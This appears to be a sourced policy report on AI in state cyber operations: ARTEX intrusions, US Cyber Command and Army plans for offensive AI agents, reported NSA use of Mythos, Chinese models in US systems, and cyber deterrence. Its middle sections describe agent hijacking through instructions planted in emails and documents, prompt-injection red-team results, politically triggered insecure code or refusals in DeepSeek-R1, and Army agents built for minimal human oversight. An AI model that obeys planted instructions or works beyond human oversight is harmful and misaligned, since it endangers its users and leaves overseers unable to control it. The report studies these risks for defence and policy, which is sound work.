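Governments and criminals have long used some of the same hacking software, but in the autumn of 2026 they adopted a new tool, ARTEX, within weeks of each other. By late November Microsoft had found Chinese state groups, including Salt Typhoon, and two North Korean state groups using it. Extortion gangs used it too. CrowdStrike thought that one person in China, probably motivated by money, carried out ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker stole the personal data of about 67,000 people.

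Investigators can use malware to identify the group that wrote it, since the same unusual code in two networks suggests the same author. But if a spy and a thief both run ARTEX with DeepSeek, their traces may look much alike. The tool also reduces differences in skill that used to help investigators. One person can now attack many organisations at once, which used to be a sign of a well-staffed group. Spies can therefore pass as thieves more easily, and investigators may also mistake thieves for spies. This matters for deterrence because a government cannot credibly punish an attacker it cannot identify.

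Some hackers both spy for governments and commit crimes for profit, which makes the two kinds of work even harder to tell apart. Amazon set up decoy systems that recorded ARTEX agents between early October and early November, and judged with moderate confidence that the activity came from several different groups linked to China. In the largest campaign, the attackers stole keys to paid AI models and used them to run agents that searched for more keys. Such an operation could supply spies with computing power as easily as it could finance criminals.

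Investigators can still use evidence that doesn't depend on the tool, such as who rented the servers, which language the operators used, when they worked, and what they took. What they took is often the most useful, because an ordinary thief has little reason to read a foreign ministry's mail for months. But to learn this, the victim has to find the intruder and watch it for a while before removing it, and agents that can take the data in minutes leave less behaviour to watch.

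## What Washington and Beijing disclose about their own use of AI in cyber operations

American agencies also break into foreign networks, but the investigators who traced attacks to AI agents wrote mostly about hackers they linked to China. Western security companies mainly study intrusions into their customers' networks, and few Chinese ministries are customers. Evidence on how the two governments use AI in cyber operations therefore comes mainly from official statements and leaks. The United States has published budgets and plans for using AI in cyberattacks, but no official appears to have described a specific operation that used it. China has published warnings about American models and denies that it hacks anyone.

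### What American commanders say on the record

US Cyber Command, which General Joshua Rudd leads alongside the NSA, defends the military's networks and attacks foreign ones. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April that the command was using AI to improve "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control". In military usage, exploitation usually means taking information from an opponent's network, so Rudd was confirming that AI helps with offensive work. He also said many of the command's AI pilot projects were "having operational impacts today". He did not name any targets or models, and an "operational impact" could be as modest as sorting stolen data faster.

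In its budget papers, Cyber Command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that part of the money would pay for AI that helps to develop targets and plan missions, in order to "increase operational throughput". The papers also mention agentic AI frameworks and language models that staff can use at several levels of classification. The command expects its requests to fall to $124 million in 2028 and about $50 million a year after that. The 2027 request, the largest of these, is about 3.5 per cent of the nearly $4 billion that Rudd said the command controls.

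Rudd's statement suggests that the command wants to run more operations because its present force is, in his words, "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that the command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that number in 2026. The count does not separate offensive missions from defensive ones, or missions that used AI from those that did not. The command's aim resembles the one TeamT5 reported among Chinese groups, of running more operations with much the same staff.

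Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports that the White House made offensive operations and AI priorities in its seven-page cyber strategy of March 2026. Rudd wrote that the strategy gave his command "additional operational latitude". Officials have also previewed a separate Pentagon strategy that stresses both priorities, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Pentagon did not appear to have published it by early December.

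Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, was unusually direct about which models it might use. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he said the command was building systems that let operators switch between models, "just in case our operators want an open-source made-in-China model". One practical advantage, which he did not mention, is that an operation run on a downloaded DeepSeek model would leave no record with any AI company, and anyone who found its traces might take it for the work of a Chinese group.

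Novotny also said that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He argued that existing military rules cover the risk to civilians, since anyone who trained a model "to go hack an entire country" would know beforehand where the hospitals and schools were. Ronzelle Green, a civilian from the intelligence agencies, replaced him in September, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026).

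### The Army's plan for agents that work alone

Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of this force, began building AI agents in April 2026. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference on 12 October that the Army was using them in missions to run, defend "or attack the network". MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* quotes him as saying that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". His examples were mostly defensive or analytical, such as a team of agents modelled on the units that protect military networks.

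A week later, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents that the same command had circulated to possible contractors about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through an opponent's systems and "neutralize" targets. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that the Army, in a question-and-answer document, described the programme as mainly offensive. That document defines neutralising a target as disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

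Some of this information is public without any leak. A notice asking companies for white papers on the tool appeared on a government contracting website on 16 July. The non-profit centre developing the tool with the Army says on its project page that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Eubank's assurance was about work "right now", so it and the project page can both be accurate, but they describe very different amounts of control. The Army wants the agents to hide and to send back as little as possible, which would prevent officers from supervising them during an operation. Most human control would have to come before launch, when operators set what the agents may attack and where.

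The Army also wants the agent to be lightweight and to work on networks with no internet connection, according to the project page. A foreign intruder on American classified networks would face the same problem, because it would have to bring the model along. Any model small enough to carry would probably be much weaker than Mythos.

Experts told The Intercept, which published Biddle's article, that such agents might pass through civilian networks like a water utility's on the way to a target. It is unclear whether the programme has produced a working tool. The command did not answer Biddle's questions, including those about preventing unintended damage.

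### The NSA and Mythos

The reports about the NSA itself are more dramatic but less well supported. In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, their job was to guide the agency's use of Mythos and adapt the model to particular purposes. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the newspaper's report to two people familiar with the arrangement, who said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

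The sources did not make clear whether the engineers or the model had any part in live operations. Some accounts of the article omitted this uncertainty. Semafor's headline, *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*, describes the agency as already hacking with the model, while TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes it as beginning to explore offensive use. TechRepublic's description better fits the evidence the Financial Times reported. An agency that adapts a model for attacks presumably intends to use it, but adapting and testing could take months.

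TechRepublic also reports that the NSA used Mythos first on its own systems and then to look for flaws in Microsoft's. The search for flaws in Microsoft's systems could serve either of the NSA's jobs, which are protecting sensitive American systems and spying on foreign ones. The agency could report a flaw to Microsoft, which could then fix it for all its users, including those in Beijing, or keep it secret as a zero-day for spying. The US government decides case by case whether to disclose the flaws its agencies find, and usually makes these decisions in secret.

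CISA, which has only a defensive role, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April, when the NSA was already using it, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The delay may have had more ordinary causes than a preference for attack over defence, since CISA had lost more than a third of its staff and Anthropic had briefed it on the model. The NSA had access even though the Pentagon, to which it belongs, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

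The public claims about American use differ greatly in how well they are supported:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI helps Cyber Command with "exploitation" and other work | Official: Rudd's written statement to the Senate |
| Cyber Command wants AI for offensive targeting and planning | Official: the budget request that Breaking Defense describes |
| The Army applies AI agents to missions that include attack, with human checks | Official: Eubank, in MeriTalk |
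| The Army wants agents that need little human oversight | A public notice and project page, and contractor documents that Biddle obtained |
| Mythos found flaws in classified American systems | An unnamed US official, who called it a red-team test, according to The Next Web |
| Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, partly to prepare offensive use | Unnamed sources of the Financial Times |
| The NSA has used Mythos to break into foreign networks | Nobody with direct knowledge, in any published account |

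If the Financial Times' sources are right, China was exposed first. The NSA had Mythos by April, while China could not be sure of having a model as good at writing exploits until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. For more than four months, Chinese government networks may have faced some of the world's best hackers using a clearly better tool.

### Chen Yixin's warning and China's accusations

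On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), published an article on the dangers of AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into attacks and carry out complex break-ins. He argued that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

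Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He accused foreign intelligence services of using AI to search the web and analyse private files for state secrets and confidential business documents, according to an AFP report in Shorouk News. That work comes before or after a break-in and does not require a model that can write exploits.

Chen may not have mentioned actual attacks because the ministry had found none, or because it had found some and an accusation would show the attacker what it could detect. Diplomacy may also have mattered, since Xi Jinping was due to meet President Trump in Washington on 24 September with AI safety on the agenda. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought the article drew a red line before those talks, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). The article also had a domestic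 purpose. Chen's first concern was AI-made rumours and fake videos that could threaten the Communist Party, and he called for stronger party control over the technology.

In October 2025 the ministry publicly accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. A wrong time signal could disrupt telephone networks, electricity grids and financial trading, so the centre would be a useful target for sabotage as well as spying. The ministry gave dates and methods for the alleged break-in, but no comparable details about Mythos.

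The alleged intrusion began in 2022, when AI models could do very little hacking, so the accusation, even if accurate, is evidence of ordinary American espionage. It also comes from an intelligence service describing its main rival, so it calls for the same caution as the claims by unnamed American officials that China was behind the breaches at the CIA and FBI.

Chen wrote nothing about China's own hacking. His article came out days after Anthropic described the group in Changsha that used Claude to search for zero-days around the clock. Martin notes that Beijing routinely denies carrying out offensive operations.

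### How flaws and models could reach China's hackers

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that make network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Few companies can fix a flaw that quickly, so the ministry receives details of many flaws that attackers could still use. Officials can use the reports to warn Chinese organisations, but if they pass them to the Ministry of State Security, its hackers get zero-days without having to find or buy them. The rules also cover foreign companies' products sold in China, and government offices in other countries often use the same products.

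AI could put many more flaws into this system. In 2026 the Chinese company 360 Security Technology presented a tool that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the "Chinese Mythos". TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* reports his claim that the tool had found 3,432 flaws and that the government had confirmed 105 of them, about 3 per cent. The rest may include real flaws that nobody has checked. Zhou admitted that the tool was 20 to 30 per cent less capable than American models. The confirmations show that Chinese officials examine flaws found by an AI tool, but they are not evidence that hackers received any of them.

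The best public evidence of Chinese preparation is a set of leaked technical documents obtained by Recorded Future News, Martin's employer. They appeared to describe a state-backed training platform. Its users rehearsed attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and the platform might also be used to train AI for such attacks. Like the Army's contractor papers, the documents show what a state was preparing to do but not whether it did it.

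Links between Chinese AI developers and the armed forces are harder to document. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party includes an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". Zhipu is another name for Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and the Cyberspace Force is the branch of China's military that handles cyber operations. The annex takes up less than a page of the roughly 50-page report and is followed by a classified annex, so the public has little basis for judging the connection.

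The committees note that Zhipu is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. The listing is a formal American finding against the company, but it doesn't prove that the Chinese military uses its models for hacking. The committees also want Congress to support American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models, which gives them a reason to stress military ties. Those ties would make little difference to access, because the Cyberspace Force can download GLM-5.3 like anyone else. They would add only earlier access, help from the company's engineers or a version trained for military work.

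Engineers at an American company reportedly give the NSA that kind of help. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published the terms on which developers work with its hackers.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Rudd told the Senate that Russia's military and intelligence hackers serve the Kremlin's aims in Ukraine and against Ukraine's Western allies, and that the Kremlin encourages or at least tolerates criminals who attack foreign targets. He did not describe any Russian use of AI. The evidence for that comes from companies, which found Russian malware that queried a language model for commands and an operator who used AI agents to disguise malware. If the Kremlin can call on criminals, their AI tools may also serve the state.

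There is more public information about AI that others may have used against Iran. Sources told the Financial Times that Iran was a possible target for Mythos, and TechRepublic mentions a March report that the Pentagon used Claude before and during the war with Iran. Semafor calls Iran a hotspot for malicious bots, but a bot's location doesn't establish who runs it. Google's cases of Iranian groups using Gemini for research and malware are better evidence of Iranian use of AI.

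North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency to pay for nuclear weapons and missiles, according to Rudd. Automation that is easy to detect suits thieves better than spies, and Microsoft has found two North Korean state groups using ARTEX. Rudd wrote only one remark about rivals' use of AI, which covered all of them together and gave no example: "Adversaries employ AI for similar purposes as we do".

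### Which way secrecy errs

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. AISI publishes the conditions of its tests, and Hunt.io worked from the attackers' files, but outsiders can't find out what the NSA did with Mythos. Chinese groups can run models on their own machines, where foreign analysts can't watch them. Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort warned in Infosecurity Magazine against confusing what investigators saw in one operation with assumptions about everything the Chinese state can do.

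Both governments probably use AI in cyber operations far more than they disclose. An agency that admitted using a model against a particular ministry would risk losing its access there and help the victim look for other intrusions. Public silence is therefore not evidence of how often, if ever, the NSA has used Mythos in operations.

Statements about plans are more likely to exaggerate. Cyber Command wrote its budget papers to win money from Congress, Zhou was promoting a product, and many military projects never produce a working tool. Officials may also exaggerate what a rival can do. Chen was arguing for tighter party control over AI, and the House committees were arguing for a new American industrial policy. Portraying a foreign model as dangerous helped both arguments.

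Differences in openness make comparisons between the two countries unreliable. The US military has to ask Congress for money and advertise for contractors, and American reporters can find officials who will talk. China discloses much less through these channels, so public documents make the United States look like the main user of AI for attacks. Company threat reports give the opposite impression. Anthropic publishes cases of foreign hackers misusing Claude, but it would be unlikely to include the NSA's authorised use of Mythos.

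## Foreign-made models inside government systems

A foreign AI model can put a government at risk without a break-in if the government's offices, contractors or suppliers use it. Staff may send sensitive information to a service abroad. Outsiders may plant text that takes control of a model working as an agent. The model may have hard-to-detect behaviour from its training, such as a tendency to write insecure code. The developer or its government may also cut off supply. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines mostly avoids the data risk and part of the supply risk, but it is still exposed to planted text and hidden behaviour.

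### How widely American organisations use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published the fullest account of Chinese models in the United States. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists the questions they asked, such as where the models came from and how companies acquire them. The committees spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from three companies, and also received classified briefings.

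Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the companies' disclosures. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI.

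The public learned which model Composer 2 was built on only when an independent developer identified it. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product without telling the customer. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on relations with China, reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

Estimates of overall use depend on what they count. The committees found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model many times while another serves millions of requests from a single copy. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) instead uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese,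 received 60 per cent of OpenRouter's American traffic, measured in tokens. That share may be too high for the whole economy, because OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The committees worried that OpenRouter's data could instead understate use, because they leave out models that companies run on their own machines.

Price explains much of the appeal. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the committees, but the gap can be much smaller for a finished task. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

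None of the three companies is a government body. Their cases are evidence of how a Chinese model could reach an agency through a supplier, but the committees did not measure how many agencies run Chinese models.

### Data sent to a foreign service

An official who types a question into DeepSeek's app or website sends it to servers in China. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese developers to support intelligence work, as Fedasiuk (2026) notes in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says DeepSeek collects personal details when users open accounts and may track their devices. Although one question may reveal little, thousands from the same ministry would reveal what it is working on.

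CyberScoop reported that the Select Committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek's website and app were a "direct channel" for gathering intelligence on Americans. That conclusion rests on where the data goes and what Chinese law allows. No published case appears to show Chinese intelligence using an official's prompts.

Downloading a model's weights removes nearly all of the risk of sending data to China, because the software that runs the weights controls any outside connection. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Data could still leave through an agent that an attacker has taken over.

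### Agents that outsiders can hijack

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and documents while it works, and it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions hidden in that material. An attacker could email an official and get the official's agent to forward files or install malware. This is called agent hijacking, and the attacker needs no connection to the model's developer.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

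The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump had ordered it in his AI plan, and the Commerce Secretary used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". It covered only one Chinese company.

CAISI found a smaller gap in July 2026. It tested agents in a simulated office, hiding attacks in invented emails, calendars and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept writing new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so an agency's local copy should be about as easy to hijack. CAISI left the American developers' extra filters on and added none to the Chinese models, which matches how people normally use each kind. The filters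 may therefore account for part of the remaining gap, and an agency could add its own to a downloaded model.

A high score against known attacks is little assurance that a model will resist a state that can write new ones. NIST reports that in an earlier test, an upgraded Claude model resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor did, but attacks designed for the new version succeeded far more often than the old ones.

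A public contest provides evidence that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 people who made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. To succeed, an attacker had to make the model do something harmful and, usually, hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, and the lowest and highest success rates were both for American models: 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

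These percentages are not estimates of real attacks, because the contestants chose which models to attack and could see the agent's earlier conversation, which an outsider usually can't. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that beat the sturdier models often worked on the weaker ones, but rarely the reverse. An agency with a weak model is therefore also exposed to attacks devised for other models.

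Running a model locally does not prevent hijacking, but the agency can limit the damage by controlling what the AI agent may read, send and change. According to Uren, DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models read, write or propose to do as untrusted.

### Behaviour that training built in

A developer can also shape what a model does through training, on purpose or by accident. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested whether political terms made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer, for example to a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model then graded the code for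 security flaws.

R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in baseline tests and 27.2 per cent of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though it works out at 43 per cent. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it.

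The effect on code is smaller than the headline suggests. The model wrote 250 programs for each description, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra flawed ones. With 120 alternative descriptions to compare, chance alone would make about six look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. But the pattern is harder to dismiss as chance because the significant triggers included Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, subjects on which one would expect Chinese censorship to have an effect. The grading is another weak point, because the AI grader could also react to political words in the code. A person checked 85 of its grades and found it 91 per cent accurate at spotting flawed code.

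CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training in political loyalty might have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in a more alarming conclusion. The measured effect may hardly matter to an American tax office, whose requests rarely mention Tibet, but it could matter more to a government that deals with these subjects every day.

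The House committees cited such research as evidence that the risks are growing. Uren found this part of their report "a bit handwavy" because its warning that ordinary tests might miss the problems applies to any AI system.

Censorship is better documented than insecure code. In *R1dacted* (2025), researchers took 10,030 questions that R1 tended to censor and put them to an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, on Microsoft's servers. It censored about 13 per cent of them. The rate is high because the questions were chosen for their sensitivity, but it is evidence that censorship can persist on a non-Chinese company's servers. Behaviour can also differ between hosts. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), R1 gave unusual answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, while the version on Amazon's servers did not.

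Downloading the weights does not remove trained behaviour, but it gives the user more ways to look for it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models' internal workings and located a feature linked to Chinese government positions in both R1 and a Qwen model. Censorship is easier to find because it affects many answers. A flaw planted to appear only after a rare phrase would be much harder to find, and no public evidence shows that any Chinese developer has planted one.

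### Supply that a foreign developer or government can end

Nobody in China can disable model weights that an agency has already downloaded, but the agency could lose access to later versions, and a model that is not updated soon falls behind newer ones. The committees warn that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

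Replacing a model can also take time. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, although it could move most other uses almost immediately. The committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison holds for cost and slow official reactions, but telecoms equipment has to be physically removed, while many programs can switch models by changing their settings. Sharma argues that the dependence comes less from the free weights than from the cloud services and other products that Chinese companies sell alongside them.

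### Bans on DeepSeek and their gaps

Governments first restricted DeepSeek agency by agency. In January 2025 the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks began blocking it. The Commerce Department, NASA and the Navy also kept it off their devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

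DHS issued the first government-wide American ban in an order signed on 24 July 2026 and published in October. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek models. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must search their own and their subcontractors' work for DeepSeek and report what they find within three business days. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) adds that CISA decides requests for exceptions and that DHS will review the order every year.

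The order names only DeepSeek, so a contractor could switch to Qwen, Kimi or GLM-5.3 and still comply. It also depends on contractors knowing what their tools contain, and users of Composer 2, for example, did not know. Unlike the civilian order, the separate orders for military and intelligence systems do not extend to products built with DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private companies, including those that run infrastructure, may still use DeepSeek unless a contract forbids it.

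The reasons DHS gave also fit the order badly. They were mostly about servers in China, account data and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, none of which affects a copy running on an agency's own machines. DHS also mentioned that the models might contain malware, but an agency can guard against that by checking the files. Hijacking and insecure code would have been better reasons to remove local copies. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

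The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want suppliers to list the models inside their products, which would close the gap that Composer 2 exposed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A ban would also be hard to enforce because, as OODA Loop's *China's AI for all offensive defies US containment playbook* points out, people can copy, alter and run software after its release.

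### American models abroad and foreign models in China

The supply risk is greater for allied governments that use closed American models, because they cannot download a copy. When the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos on 12 June 2026, organisations in 15 countries had already joined Project Glasswing. An ally that relied on such a model to find flaws in its own networks could lose it because of a dispute in Washington. American courts can also order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Allies may reasonably trust those courts more than Chinese intelligence law, but they still depend on a foreign legal system.

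China restricts foreign models more tightly. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A foreign developer would have to accept those terms. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and officials who used it through the grey market would be sending their questions to an American company.

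### The case for running open weights locally

For a state that has no leading developer of its own, a downloaded Chinese model may be safer than a service that a foreign company controls. The state keeps its data, decides when the model changes and can test one fixed version for as long as it likes. It can also run the model on a network without an internet connection. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the example of logs and vulnerability reports that cannot easily leave an organisation's systems. An organisation that runs the model itself has to provide the access controls and monitoring that a developer would otherwise handle.

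The comparison looks like this for a government outside both the United States and China:

| Risk | Chinese online service | Chinese weights on its own servers | Closed American service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches a foreign state | High | Low, unless an attacker hijacks the agent | Depends on American law and the contract |
| Outsiders hijack an agent | Present | Present; the government must add its own filters | Present, though the best results so far are American |
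| Training has built in unwanted behaviour | Present | Present, but easier to study | Possible, and harder for outsiders to study |
| Supply ends | At any time | Only for new versions and support | At any time |

The choice of model also depends on the job. A Chinese model that summarises documents on an isolated network can do little harm beyond slanting its summaries. The same model would be poorly suited to working as an agent that reads outside email and can change files, unless it had done well in hijacking tests. Code needs a security review whichever model wrote it, since R1 produced serious flaws in about one program in five even when the prompt contained no political terms.

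A government could avoid much of the trade-off by running an open-weight model from a friendly country, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees want Congress to support American open-weight models, which would also give allies an alternative that Washington could not easily withdraw.

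## What deterrence in cyberspace requires, and which parts AI changes

A government that chooses its own AI models carefully still faces intruders who use other models. No defence keeps out every skilled attacker, so governments also try to persuade rivals that attacking isn't worth it. They can do this by threatening consequences such as sanctions (deterrence by punishment) or by making attacks unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). AI makes attacks cheaper, which weakens deterrence if nothing else changes. But AI may change how fast defenders fix flaws, how often they identify the attacker, and how willing they are to respond.

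### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

Most ideas about deterrence come from the Cold War. A government hit by a nuclear missile would have known who launched it, the damage would have been certain and enormous, and using one bomb would not have made the next less effective. Hacking has none of these features. Investigators may need months to name a suspect. A state that retaliates by hacking can't be sure what it will break, and its victim will then fix the flaw it used. Retaliation can't disarm the hackers, since they need little more than computers and an internet connection.

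Cyber weapons also need more secrecy than nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can test a bomb in front of its rivals and still have the rest of its arsenal. Cyber weapons often depend on zero-days, which become useless once shown to a potential attacker (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019). Attackers therefore rarely know what retaliation they would face.

The United States has tried to prevent every nuclear attack, but it treats most hacking more like crime, which it tries to reduce without expecting to end it. Nye (2017) uses this comparison in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* to argue that continued attacks don't prove that deterrence has failed. A government also doesn't have to answer hacking with hacking. Nye takes a ladder of responses from a 2009 study by the strategist Martin Libicki, which runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyberattack to physical and finally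 nuclear force. Libicki was writing about punishment, but he thought defence should play the greater role.

### Grave attacks and the grey zone

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else" (quoted in Nye). An attack that blacks out a country needs long preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. The victim will also assign its best investigators and have strong reason to respond. A modest theft of files takes less preparation and gives the victim less reason to investigate or respond. So the chance of identifying an attacker tends to rise with the harm done, and attacks cluster in a grey zone, where they do harm but not enough to provoke a strong response.

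An attacker trying to force a concession has to reveal what it wants, which narrows the list of suspects. Espionage involves no demand, so it provides this clue less often.

Nye accepts that there is a grey zone but thinks governments can still dissuade attackers through punishment and denial, the two classic means, and through entanglement and norms. Entanglement deters a state when attacking would also hurt its own interests. For example, China's economy would suffer if a Chinese cyberattack shut down the American power grid. Entanglement has little effect on North Korea, which trades with few countries. Norms are shared rules, and a state that breaks them damages its reputation. Nye thinks a rule against attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, is more practical than a ban on certain programs, because the same code can be harmless or harmful depending on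 who uses it.

Nye's best evidence of progress is the September 2015 agreement in which Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers the year before and then threatened sanctions. China had previously refused to distinguish commercial theft from other spying. The promise did not cover espionage against governments, and Nye was unsure how far Chinese behaviour changed.

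### The case for persistence

In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Fischerkeller and Harknett reject deterrence as an approach to cyberspace. They argue that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but networks keep states in constant contact and someone is always probing. In Fifth Domain's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), Harknett called the result an "offense-persistent" environment. A defender can stop one attack but barely reduce the opponent's capacity to launch the next.

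Some strategists propose persistence instead of deterrence. A state would continually look for weaknesses in its own systems and its rivals', fix or exploit them before its rivals do, and disrupt hostile operations as they develop. Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, contrasts this with the American strategy of 2011, which relied on restraint and the threat of force, and argues that restraint let less scrupulous states gain ground. US Cyber Command adopted similar language in a vision statement of April 2018.

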